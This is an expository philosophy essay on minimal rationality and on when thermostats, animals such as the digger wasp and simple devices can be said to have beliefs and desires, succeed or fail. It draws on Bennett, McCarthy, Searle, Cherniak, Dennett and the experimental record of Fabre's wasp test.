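# Minimal rationality and how simple goal-directed systems can be said to succeed or fail

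## What it takes for a system to want, to believe and to fail

Minimal rationality is the assumption that a system acts, often enough though not always, in ways that would fulfil its desires if its beliefs were true. People constantly make this assumption about one another, mostly without noticing. Philosophers and scientists also make it about animals, and about simple devices such as thermostats, when they attribute particular desires and beliefs to them to explain what they do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the general practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

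Attributing desires and beliefs to a system also gives an observer grounds for judging that it has got something wrong, which a description of its mechanism alone does not. But the judgement depends on which desires and beliefs the observer attributes, and many different combinations can fit the same behaviour.

### The triangle

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett starts from what he calls the belief-desire-behaviour triangle, the idea that a thinking system "does what it thinks will bring about what it wants". He illustrates it with a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing its switch will make it so, and closes the switch. The quotation marks around "wants" and "thinks" are Bennett's. He grants that the thermostat has the right structure, but ultimately rejects this account of it as false.

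The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that gives a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he offered the nickel-taking state as a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett rejects this because a machine in that state does nothing that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel; it stands there until somebody puts one in. A state that merely changes how a machine responds to a coin is not a desire, because no belief guides the machine towards getting the coin.

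So desires and beliefs explain a system's behavior only together. A desire for warmth leads to no particular movement unless the system also has a belief about what causes warmth, and a belief about which switch turns on the heat won't move a system that is indifferent to temperature. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, requires only that an agent attempt some, and not necessarily all, of the actions that suit its desires given its beliefs.

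### Content, and three ways of going wrong

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this will infer that he believes she will be there and expect him to act accordingly, for example by staying home.

The content of a belief is what it represents as true, and the content of a desire is what is wanted. Jay's belief has the content that Sally will be at the party. Its truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true, is that she is there. The fulfilment condition of his desire, the state of affairs that would satisfy it, is that the two do not meet that evening. Jay need not know whether either condition holds. Fulfilment is not a feeling of satisfaction, so a desire can be fulfilled while the person who has it is still worrying about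 it.

Jay can go wrong in three ways.

- **Failure:** he acts on his desire and it goes unfulfilled. He stays at home and Sally rings the doorbell.
- **Error:** one of his beliefs is false. He thinks Sally is at the party, and she is in bed with flu.
- **Lapse:** he acts against what his own desires and beliefs recommend. He wants to avoid her, knows where she will be, and drifts along to the party out of habit.

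A system can make a mistake and still get what it wants. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally and expects her to be at a party. If he stays home but Sally has flu and was never going to go, he has acted on a false belief and still avoided her. If he drifts to the party anyway and her taxi breaks down on the way, he has failed to act on what he wants and believes, and avoids her only by luck.

Failure is harder to separate from error. Suppose Sally rings Jay's doorbell on her way to the party. Jay was right about her plans for the evening, but he had also wrongly assumed that she would not stop at his house. In general, if a system does what is rational given its desires and beliefs, and those beliefs would together guarantee success if they were true, then a failure means that at least one of them is false. The guarantee is necessary because someone who bets that a die will not land on six can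 be right about the odds, choose sensibly and still lose.

An observer can define failure without mentioning belief. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does this mathematically for simple agents. For each state of the agent, there is a set of states of its surroundings that satisfy its goal, and the agent has failed if the surroundings are ever outside the set for its current state.

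### One creature and two dishes

A creature stands between two dishes of food and goes to the one on the left. An observer who assumes that it is minimally rational will find too many pairs of desire and belief that could explain the move. The creature may want sweet food and believe that the left dish is sweet, or want bitter food and believe that the left dish is bitter. It may also want to avoid sweet food and believe that the right dish is sweet.

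Now the observer tastes the food and finds that the left dish is bitter. If the creature wanted sweet food, it has failed, and its belief about the dish was false. It has succeeded, and its belief was true, if it wanted bitter food. The creature moves the same way and eats the same food in both cases. The verdicts for every way of filling the dishes are as follows.

| Attribution | Left bitter, right sweet | Both bitter | Left sweet, right bitter | Both sweet |
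|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants sweet food, believes the left dish is sweet | Fails; belief false | Fails; belief false | Succeeds; belief true | Succeeds; belief true |
| Wants bitter food, believes the left dish is bitter | Succeeds; belief true | Succeeds; belief true | Fails; belief false | Fails; belief false |
| Wants to avoid sweet food, believes the right dish is sweet | Succeeds; belief true | Succeeds; belief false | Fails; belief false | Fails; belief true |

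In this table, the sweet-avoiding creature succeeds on a false belief when both dishes are bitter and fails on a true belief when both are sweet. These odd results arise because the attribution is incomplete. Believing that the right dish is sweet gives the creature no reason to go left unless it also believes that the left dish is not sweet. Even then, an animal that only wanted to avoid sweetness could have stayed where it was. The observer has to add the second belief, and probably hunger as well. Attributions tend to grow like this, and each added belief or desire could have been different.

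More observation would not settle whether the creature wants sweet food or bitter food. Suppose the experimenter swaps the dishes in full view and the creature follows the sweet food wherever it goes. A creature that wanted sweet food and recognised it would do this, but so would one that wanted bitter food and consistently mistook sweet for bitter. Exchanging "sweet" and "bitter" in both the desire and the belief changes no predicted movement. We could rule out the second explanation by assuming that the creature's beliefs about food are mostly true, which is reasonable for an animal with a working tongue, but minimal rationality does not include that assumption. It constrains only the combination of belief and desire, so either can vary as long as the other varies with it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) makes the same point about agents in general,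 arguing that behaviour reveals an agent's preferences only to someone who already knows its beliefs, and vice versa.

Allowing for lapses makes even more explanations of the creature's behavior possible. It might want sweet food and believe that the dish on the right is sweet, but have gone left through carelessness. One such slip is plausible, but an observer who could invoke slips without limit could attribute any beliefs and desires to any system. The definition of minimal rationality therefore includes the words "often enough".

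The example raises two questions. If a system is minimally rational, which of its inner states can an observer justifiably call desires, and which beliefs? What could count as success for the system before anyone has assigned it any beliefs?

McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology* that an observer can legitimately predict some events from assumptions about later ones, and must then add something resembling fallible beliefs to refine the explanation. In the example of the dishes, this might mean that if the creature ends up at the sweet food nine times in ten, an observer can predict its path from where it will end up, without mentioning what it thinks. If on the tenth trial it walks to an empty dish that smells of honey, a false belief can explain why. The account starts with outcomes and adds beliefs later, as the question about success requires.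 Still, where a system usually ends up is a poor guide to what it wants, as with moths that end up at lamps.

### The circularity problem

The triangle suggests defining desire and belief by what they do. The philosopher Jason Stanley quotes Robert Stalnaker's well-known version of this definition in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. On Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

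The creature at the dishes has a desire, D, and a belief, B. On these accounts, D is a desire for whatever going left would bring about if B were true, and B is true in whatever circumstances going left would fulfil D. Substituting the account of B into the account of D makes D a desire for whatever going left would bring about in circumstances where going left fulfils D. This holds equally well whether D is a desire for sweet food, bitter food or an empty dish.

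The circularity problem is that the content of desires explains the content of beliefs, and the content of beliefs explains the content of desires, so neither explanation can start. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006) examines Jamie Whyte's two principles. Whyte saw this problem in his own version and proposed that a few desires must get their content in some other way.

Two things can legitimately be defined in terms of each other. The philosopher David Lewis worked out a method for this, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set out step by step in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. We first take the claims about the mind that everyone accepts, such as that bodily damage typically causes pain and that pain typically causes aversion, and join them into one long sentence. We then replace each mental term with a variable, which leaves only logical vocabulary, variables,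 and physical descriptions of what affects the creature and how it behaves. If exactly one set of states stands in all the relations the sentence describes, pain is defined as whichever of those states occupies the place of "pain", and likewise for belief and the other mental states. No mental term appears in the definition of another, so the definitions are not circular.

School algebra has the same structure. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 together fix x at 7 and y at 3, which neither does alone. But x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20 do not fix x or y, because the second equation is the first one doubled and adds no information.

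Stalnaker's two dispositions, taken by themselves, have the same problem as the doubled equation. Lewis's method removes the mental terms, and "fulfilled" and "true" have to go with them, since those are the notions that need explaining. This leaves roughly the claim that there are two sorts of state, that each state is paired with a condition, and that a state of one sort combines with a state of the other to cause behaviour that brings about the first state's condition if the second's holds. The claim is true whether the creature's states are paired with sweetness or with bitterness, so it doesn't distinguish fulfilment from any other way of matching a state to an outcome. Lewis had many more commonplaces to draw on, including some about what causes mental states, so this objection applies to the two definitions alone and leaves open how his fuller theory fares.

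Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set two conditions for any attempt to explain belief and desire in physical terms. The explanation must rest on something that the physical facts settle directly, or it will be circular. It must also rule out every "deviant scenario", in which all the physical facts are the same but the creature has different beliefs. The rival accounts of the two-dish creature are small-scale deviant scenarios. Avoiding circularity does not automatically rule them out, because a fact might settle what one desire is for and still leave several sets of beliefs possible.

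Stalnaker also held that beliefs indicate facts, much as a tree's rings indicate its age. Under optimal conditions, a creature has a belief only if that belief is true. If, under such conditions, the creature's inner state occurs only when the left dish is sweet, then the state indicates sweetness on the left, which counts against the bitter-seeking account. This is a serious proposal, but it must explain "optimal" without covertly appealing to what the creature believes or is trying to do. Indication is also not enough for belief, since tree rings believe nothing. Stalnaker agreed that an indicating state counts as a belief only if it is connected, through desire, with action, so something else must still determine what the creature desires.

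### Anchors, and two meanings of "prior beliefs"

An anchor is a fact that fixes some fulfilment conditions without assuming any beliefs, and so breaks the circle. It must do this "without prior beliefs", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In one sense, prior beliefs are belief contents that an observer assumes before judging success, where "prior" refers to the order of explanation. For example, an observer relies on a prior belief if they first decide that the creature believes the left dish is sweet and then conclude from this that it wanted sweet food.

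In Bayesian theory, the mathematics of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives. If the creature starts with a probability of 0.5 that the left dish is sweet, and then catches a scent from it that sweet dishes give off 80 per cent of the time and bitter ones 20 per cent, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.8. This becomes the prior for the next sniff. McGregor and colleagues use the word in this sense. For an interpretation to be consistent, they require that if an observer can treat the system as having a certain prior now, the observer can also treat it as having the matching updated belief after new sensory information.

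A theory can attribute to a system beliefs that precede evidence without taking those beliefs as the starting point of its explanation. In Virgo and colleagues' account, the observer first chooses the goal and then derives the beliefs, which change with each sensor reading much as Bayesian beliefs do. They are simpler than Bayesian priors because they are sets of possibilities with no probabilities attached. The circularity problem concerns only the order of explanation, so assigning probabilities to the system's beliefs would not solve it.

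Several kinds of fact might anchor what a system wants. One is reward. If eating sweet food ends the creature's search and makes it more likely to repeat whatever led it there, then it wanted sweet food. Another is biological function, on the view that a state aims at whatever effect led natural selection to preserve it in the creature's ancestors. An observer may also choose a standard, as an engineer does in writing a specification, and work out the system's beliefs from that. Best overall fit is an anchor only in a loose sense, because it doesn't fix any desire in advance. It selects the complete assignment of desires and beliefs that makes the most sense of everything the system does and everything that happens to it.

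## The thermostat: when one mechanism explains everything

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. These correspond to three conditions. The thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy also ascribed to it a single goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, whether about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on.

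McCarthy thought it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, attributing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He chose the thermostat because its simplicity makes clear what attributing a belief involves, and partly, he admitted, to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy.

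The thermostat, like the creature at the two dishes, can be given rival accounts. Suppose it wants the room to be uncomfortable, and believes the room is comfortable exactly when it isn't. It turns the heat on in a cold room and off in a hot one, each time to spoil the comfort it believes is there. In a pleasant room it believes it has what it wants, so it does nothing. McCarthy has some grounds for rejecting this account, because he prefers attributions in which a machine gets new beliefs by observation, through its inputs. He did not expect radically different accounts to do equally well by his criteria, and compared attribution to codebreaking, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. But a thermostat has only three states and one switch, so it may be simple enough to allow more than one account, as a very short message can.

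Dennett's intentional stance covers the thermostat for a different reason. According to *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026), an observer who takes this stance attributes to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, but need not think it really has them. These beliefs and desires are fictions justified by the good predictions they produce, and "it thinks the room is cold" does predict what a thermostat will do. Dennett also held that no sharp line divides thermostats from more capable systems. If an engineer keeps adding sensors and ways of heating the house, no single addition gives the system its first real belief.

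### Searle's objection

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle answered McCarthy that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to "the hunk of metal on the wall" is false. Searle says he is asserting this without argument, but he describes what he thinks the thermostat lacks. Real beliefs have content and can be true or false, strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If thermostats had beliefs, he argues, minds would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain how a mind differs from a liver. He thinks we say that a door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

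McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to attribute beliefs to telephones and light switches. He would attribute beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is sometimes the case for thermostats. An adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will understand what happens next. McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which nobody would need if sets never had more than one member, but which belong in any general theory of number.

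McCarthy's criteria answer the charge that minds would be everywhere. They favour the fewest beliefs that account for what a thing does, so a stone gets none, and he found it hard to attribute beliefs even to cars, which are far more complicated than thermostats. His comparison of thermostats with the numbers 0 and 1 is less convincing. Mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers because the laws of arithmetic apply to them, whereas Searle denies that what is true of belief applies to thermostats at all. The result of McCarthy's test also depends on who applies it. Talk of belief may be the best way for a child to express what she knows about the thermostat, but a heating engineer has a better way. Searle insisted that whether something has a mind cannot be "in the eye of the beholder", and McCarthy's reply does not meet that demand.

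### The unity condition

Bennett proposed a test that depends on the system, not on who is describing it. The test does not apply to Block's vending machine, which responds to a nickel but does nothing to get one. There would be a stronger case that the machine wants nickels if it flashed its lights at passers-by who had change in their pockets. A thermostat, by contrast, closes its switch before the room warms up, and closing the switch warms the room.

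So the thermostat has the right structure. It can be described in terms of a goal, as doing what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees. Bennett then replaces this with a description of the switch, which closes whenever the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The new description doesn't mention 68 degrees, and an engineer can explain why the switch behaves this way without mentioning beliefs or desires. Both descriptions cover the same behaviour, and Bennett argues that in such cases the mechanical one should prevail and the one in terms of wanting and thinking is false.

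Bennett turns this into a general requirement, the unity condition. A single account in terms of one goal must cover some range of the system's behaviour, so that on each occasion the system acted as it did because it thought this was the way to get what it wanted. In addition, no single mechanical generalisation may cover that same range. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree. If thousands of different mechanisms lie behind an animal's search for food, it clearly has beliefs and desires. If there are only a few, attributing beliefs and desires to it is "permissible but not very good".

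Bennett tests the idea on a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. People would naturally say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue will get it. Bennett then supposes that one simple mechanism triggers the tongue when a fly is near and aims it according to the fly's position. He expects thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this as evidence that they already accept something like the unity condition.

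Bennett also has an argument that does not rely on anyone's reaction. Chemistry can explain each of an animal's movements, usually in more depth than psychology can. He thinks beliefs and desires are still worth mentioning because an animal may seek food in many ways, on many different cues, with nothing chemical that unites just these occasions. An observer who knows that it wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which muscles it will use. Bennett does not rest his case on gaps in chemistry. He finds it incredible that some movements have no chemical explanation, and he thinks it would be a poor defence of belief and desire to say only that nobody yet knows the chemistry.

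### What the occasions have in common

The condition needs an account of what makes a generalisation mechanical, or else "whenever there are signs of food, the animal does something likely to get it" would count as mechanical. For Bennett, a mechanical generalisation links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output. Inputs of one sensory kind are alike in themselves, such as instances of a certain smell, while inputs of one evidential kind are alike only in what they are evidence for. The smell of a rabbit, its tracks in the snow and a rustle in the grass belong to one evidential kind because they have little in common except that each suggests a rabbit nearby.

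Outputs divide in the same way. Movements of one motor kind are alike as movements, while those of one instrumental kind are alike only in what they are likely to achieve. For example, running, digging and keeping still can all be ways of getting a meal. The thermostat has one sensory kind of input, its own temperature, and one motor kind of output, the position of its switch. Different temperatures count as the same kind of input because Bennett groups together inputs that differ only in the settings of a few parameters.

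Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, shows how an observer might apply the distinction. Suppose an animal makes a certain cry whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle. It may want to warn its group about a predator, or it may simply be built to cry at black patches. The observer then finds that dozens of other kinds of stimulus also set off the cry. If a faint smell was present every time, a single rule linking stimulus to response is enough to explain the cries. But if the occasions share nothing except that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, the best single account of the cries has to mention predators. Bennett takes this as grounds for saying that the animal believes a predator is nearby.

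This procedure helps to settle both whether the animal has a belief and what the belief is about. The content comes from whatever the occasions on which the animal acts have in common. The procedure gives no reason to attribute a belief to the thermostat, because the occasions on which it acts have its own temperature in common, and an observer can state that without supposing that the thermostat believes anything.

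### Davidson and Peacocke

The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to imply that an animal could lose its beliefs because a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that whether the animal has beliefs depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. The discovery would show that the attribution had been wrong all along. Someone might then worry that we know too little about nervous systems to be confident that any animal has beliefs. Bennett answered that if an animal runs, climbs, digs, swims and keeps quiet to get its food, guided by sight, smell and sound, a single mechanism is very unlikely to be behind it all.

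The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have beliefs and desires about catching them. Bennett divides this into two cases. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that thought is guiding it. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, it does look guided by thought, but it also satisfies the unity condition, because no single sensory kind covers all the clues.

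The reply works for the second case, but in the first Bennett has only set his own intuition against Peacocke's. A creature might also catch flies by a single reflex and yet stalk them, wait for them and remember where they gather. The reflex would be poor evidence that it wants flies, but the rest of its behaviour could be better evidence. An observer should therefore apply the condition to all the creature's behaviour towards flies before concluding that it does not want them.

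### What it means to assume rationality

A thermostat with beliefs and a goal is not necessarily rational. Datteri makes this point with a robot vacuum cleaner. Suppose an observer thinks that the robot wants to recharge and believes that its docking station is in the kitchen. The observer cannot predict where it will go without also assuming some connection between these states and its movements. The observer might assume that the robot does whatever is most rational, or only that it turns towards a room whenever it wants to recharge and believes that the station is there. Both assumptions predict that it will head for the kitchen, but the second does so even if going there would be foolish. The observer could also attribute patterns of bad reasoning to the robot.

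We can explain McCarthy's thermostat with just one regularity, which is that it calls for heat when it "believes" the room is too cold. Assuming that the thermostat is rational would change what we expect it to do when calling for heat stopped working. A person who wants a warm room and finds that the furnace won't light will look for a blanket. Someone who seriously thought the thermostat was rational should expect it to try something else too, if it had another option and could detect that the furnace was out.

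Datteri argues that research on how people interpret robots mostly misses this difference. The InStance test, a widely used questionnaire, presents 34 short picture stories about a robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards another player's cards, and participants move a slider between two descriptions, one saying that it was trying to cheat and the other that it was unbalanced for a moment. A participant who chooses cheating has attributed a desire to iCub, but may still expect it to pursue that desire stupidly or mechanically.

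An older experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, which Datteri suggests as a possible model, comes closer to testing for rationality. Twelve-month-old infants repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a certain point. When the obstacle was removed, they were more surprised if the ball followed the same curve than if it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. In Bennett's terms, they seem to have grouped the ball's movements by an instrumental kind, taking the shortest way to the point, rather than by the motor kind they had watched.

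### A candle, a dead furnace and a stuck switch

If we attribute McCarthy's three beliefs and one goal to a thermostat with Bennett's figures in a room at 60 degrees, the thermostat can go wrong in several ways.

If someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, its temperature rises past 70 degrees, the switch opens, the furnace stops and the room gets colder. The thermostat "believes" that the room is too hot, and this error leads to a failure. Turning off the heat is the right response to that belief, so this is not a lapse. But this diagnosis assumes that the belief is about the room. If it were about the thermostat's own temperature, it would be true. Nothing in the thermostat's workings favours either reading. We take the belief to be about the room because people hung the thermostat there to keep themselves warm, which supports Searle's view that they are lending it their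 own purposes.

In the next case, the candle is gone but the furnace is broken. The thermostat registers the cold correctly and closes its switch, but the room stays at 60. The thermostat has failed, but whether it has also made an error depends on which beliefs the observer attributes to it. McCarthy attributes no beliefs about the furnace to the thermostat, so on his account it has made no mistake, whereas Bennett's description of the triangle includes the "thought" that closing the switch will warm the room, which is now false.

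If the furnace works but the switch has jammed open, the thermostat "believes" that the room is too cold, "wants" it to be OK, and does nothing. This looks like a lapse and not, strictly, a failure, because the thermostat has not acted on its goal at all. Another observer might regard the switch as the thermostat's arm and say that it tried to turn on the heat and failed. It would then be no more irrational than a person who fails to lift a paralysed arm. A third observer might identify the belief with the position of the switch. An open switch would then never mean "too cold", and the jam would have produced a mistaken belief. The labels depend on where the observer draws the line between the thermostat's beliefs, its actions and the equipment it acts with, and there is little reason to draw it in one place rather than another in a device this simple.

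An engineer can describe all three breakdowns without these labels, but not with Bennett's mechanical generalisation alone. The switch opens at 70 degrees with the candle and closes at 66 with the dead furnace, both in line with the generalisation. Only the jammed switch departs from it. To say that anything is wrong in the other two cases, the engineer needs a standard, such as that the room should stay near 68 degrees. This standard reintroduces the goal that Bennett removed, though not necessarily as a desire. The psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis predicts behaviour by working out what would be optimal for a given goal. Datteri notes that it allows one to say that a thermostat's goal is a certain range of temperatures without implying that the thermostat wants this. Virgo and colleagues' mathematical account of regulators also begins with a goal.

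To judge that the heating has failed, we therefore need a standard, but we don't need to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. The words "error" and "lapse" help us locate the fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The cause was a stuck valve, and neither thermostat had made a mistake. He would also say that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because the person repairing it then knows to leave the sensor alone.

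An engineer could describe the same possibilities in terms of sensor readings without losing anything. The vocabulary of belief is more useful for McCarthy's example of a computer that serves many users and refuses to run one user's program. It may "believe" that he has used up his quota, or that he has just had a turn. Someone can often test these explanations with little knowledge of how the system works inside.

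### Having desires, or being worth describing that way

Bennett presents the unity condition as a test of whether a system really has beliefs and desires. When a single mechanism explains the behaviour, he says that an account in terms of wanting and thinking is false. But his argument shows only that such an account adds nothing to the mechanical one, and an account can be redundant and still true. One simple mechanism explains everything a mousetrap does, yet it is still true that the mousetrap is for catching mice. To conclude that the account is false, Bennett needs the further premise that a system has a desire only if attributing it explains something that nothing simpler explains. Peacocke's example challenges that premise.

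Bennett's condition is more than a guide to convenient ways of talking. As the reply to Davidson makes clear, whether a system meets it depends on how many mechanisms there are, whether or not anyone has counted them. McCarthy observes that the same three beliefs fit thermostats with quite different ways of measuring temperature. Although no single mechanism covers all these thermostats, this does not help any of them meet the condition, which concerns the behaviour of one system. Saying that they all do the same job adequately describes what they share.

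The condition is easier to defend as a test of whether a system's behaviour has a pattern that only beliefs and desires can capture. If it does, an observer has good reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the system. The thermostat's behaviour has no such pattern, so nobody needs to say that it wants the room to be warm, but this doesn't prove that it lacks that desire.

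## The digger wasp: how much irrationality an agent can show

A digger wasp does much more than a thermostat. The female digs a burrow, hunts down a cricket, paralyses it with her sting, drags it home, lays her eggs beside it and closes the hole, so that the grubs have fresh food when they hatch. Although it is natural to say that she wants the cricket in the burrow, an old experiment on one step of this routine persuaded many philosophers and cognitive scientists that she is more like a thermostat than she seems.

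### Forty visits

When a wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a cricket to her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance, goes inside briefly, apparently to check the burrow, and then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone to check again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in a 1963 popular book about the brain. In his version, an experimenter once moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

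Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, follows the anecdote through the cognitive sciences. Dennett quoted it in 1973 as an example of a mechanical explanation that doesn't refer to beliefs and desires, and he was still referring to the anecdote thirty years later. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. In 1984 Dennett used the word to describe a common fear about free will, that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

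The story is persuasive because it seems to show what triggers the wasp's visit to the burrow. One look should have been enough if she went in to find out whether the burrow was safe. If she goes in forty times, the arrival of a cricket at the entrance seems more likely to set off the visit, much as cold closes a thermostat's switch. In Bennett's terms, this would be one sensory kind of input leading to one motor kind of output.

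### What the wasps did

The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and published his results in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. He then visited a second colony of the same species. There the first wasp fell for the trick two or three times, then took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours sooner or later did the same. A third colony behaved like the first. Fabre, who believed that instincts never change, treated the second colony as the exception.

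Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that broke off the routine. Wooldridge left out the American wasp, which the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had tested on several days. She repeated the visit four times on one day, four on another and seven on the last, and each day she finally dragged her grasshopper in without visiting again.

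Later researchers also got varied results. Gerard Baerends could make wasps of a related species, *Ammophila adriaansei*, repeat the visit up to twenty times before they stopped. Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repetitions from *Ammophila sabulosa*.

In the largest test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann took 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species and moved each one's prey to fifteen different places around the entrance, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop by dragging the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out. Wooldridge's story is therefore a fair description of only some wasps of this species.

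Even the repetition may be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some of his wasps went inside to turn round and come out head first to grab the caterpillar, so their "inspection" was part of getting it in.

Teschner also watched a wasp, number 91, whose burrow was on a steep sandy slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away without him moving it. She carried it up six times, and each time she failed to grab it quickly enough after turning. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, and used her legs to stop it slipping while she turned round.

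### Cherniak's minimum

How badly can a creature behave and still have beliefs and desires? Cherniak answers by ruling out the two extremes.

The stricter extreme is ideal rationality, which requires a creature to do everything that is "apparently appropriate", meaning every action that would tend to satisfy its desires according to its own beliefs. By this standard, someone who forgets an umbrella once has no beliefs at all. The standard also requires unlimited powers of reasoning, because knowing what to do may depend on working out something very difficult. Generations of mathematicians accepted the axioms of arithmetic, badly wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from them, and never found out, but nobody concludes that they did not believe the axioms. Cherniak calls having limited time and memory "the finitary predicament", and he argues that even a creature with the resources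 of a whole galaxy would be in it. Trying to meet the ideal would also be irrational, because a creature that checked every consequence of its beliefs would have no time to eat.

At the other extreme, a creature's beliefs and desires would put no constraint on what it does. It might want to stay dry, believe that it is raining, and be no more likely to take shelter than to do anything else. Attributing these states to it wouldn't help us predict its behavior, and nothing it did could count against the attribution. Yet people predict one another from beliefs and desires all the time. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing, for example, expects the driver to stop because the driver can see them and doesn't want to hit them.

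Cherniak's condition is that a creature with a particular set of beliefs and desires "would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of those actions which are apparently appropriate". He adds that it must not attempt too many inappropriate ones. Without this addition, a creature that moved at random would meet the condition for any set of beliefs and desires, because given enough time it would do some of the appropriate things.

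The companion condition is that the creature would make some, though not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful to it. Suppose a man believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam. If he never draws conclusions from beliefs like these, he cannot act on what he supposedly believes. The creature does not need language to make inferences. Cherniak counts a young child as making one when its beliefs and desires lead it, in the right way, to do something appropriate.

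Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard of rationality below perfection. Cherniak replies that the creature's own psychology can. Failing to draw an easy conclusion counts against a creature more than failing to draw a hard one, and a conclusion is harder if the creature does not have the relevant beliefs in mind together. This is a reasonable answer for people, whose memory and reasoning psychologists have studied at length. It gives less guidance about wasps, since an observer would have to know what a wasp finds easy before deciding whether she had met the standard.

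### Which desires and beliefs fit the wasp

The table below applies Cherniak's condition to five combinations of desire and belief, first for a wasp that repeats the visit forty times, as in the anecdote, and then for one that stops after a few repetitions.

| Attribution | Repeats forty times | Breaks off after a few |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cricket inside; believes the burrow is clear and she can drag it in now | Doubtful: forty lapses in a row | Passes: a few lapses, then the appropriate action |
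| Wants the cricket inside; believes the burrow needs checking whenever the cricket has moved | Passes: every visit is appropriate | Passes if the belief changes along the way |
| Wants the cricket inside; believes she must turn round in the burrow before she can grab it | Passes: every visit is appropriate | Passes if she finds another way to turn |
| Wants the cricket to stay at the entrance; believes that carrying it there and leaving it will achieve this | Fits the test, but fails once she is left alone and drags it in | Fails: she drags it in during the test |
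| Wants the cricket far away; believes that carrying it to the entrance brings it nearer | Fails | Fails |

The condition rules out the last combination because such a wasp should avoid fetching the cricket. But, as with the creature at the two dishes, it does not rule out the desire on its own. A wasp that wanted the cricket far away would meet the condition if she also believed that every step towards the burrow took the cricket further away.

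The first row matters most for Dennett's use of the story. Even the wasp in the anecdote fetches the cricket back forty times, which is appropriate if she wants it inside, so she meets the requirement to attempt some appropriate actions. Her forty useless visits might break the rule against too many inappropriate ones, but Cherniak gives no number, and everything else she does for the nest counts in her favour. So even if every *Sphex* behaved as Wooldridge described, that alone would not show that they don't want to get crickets into burrows. It would be better evidence that they don't believe the burrow is clear, or that they can't use this belief when it would help.

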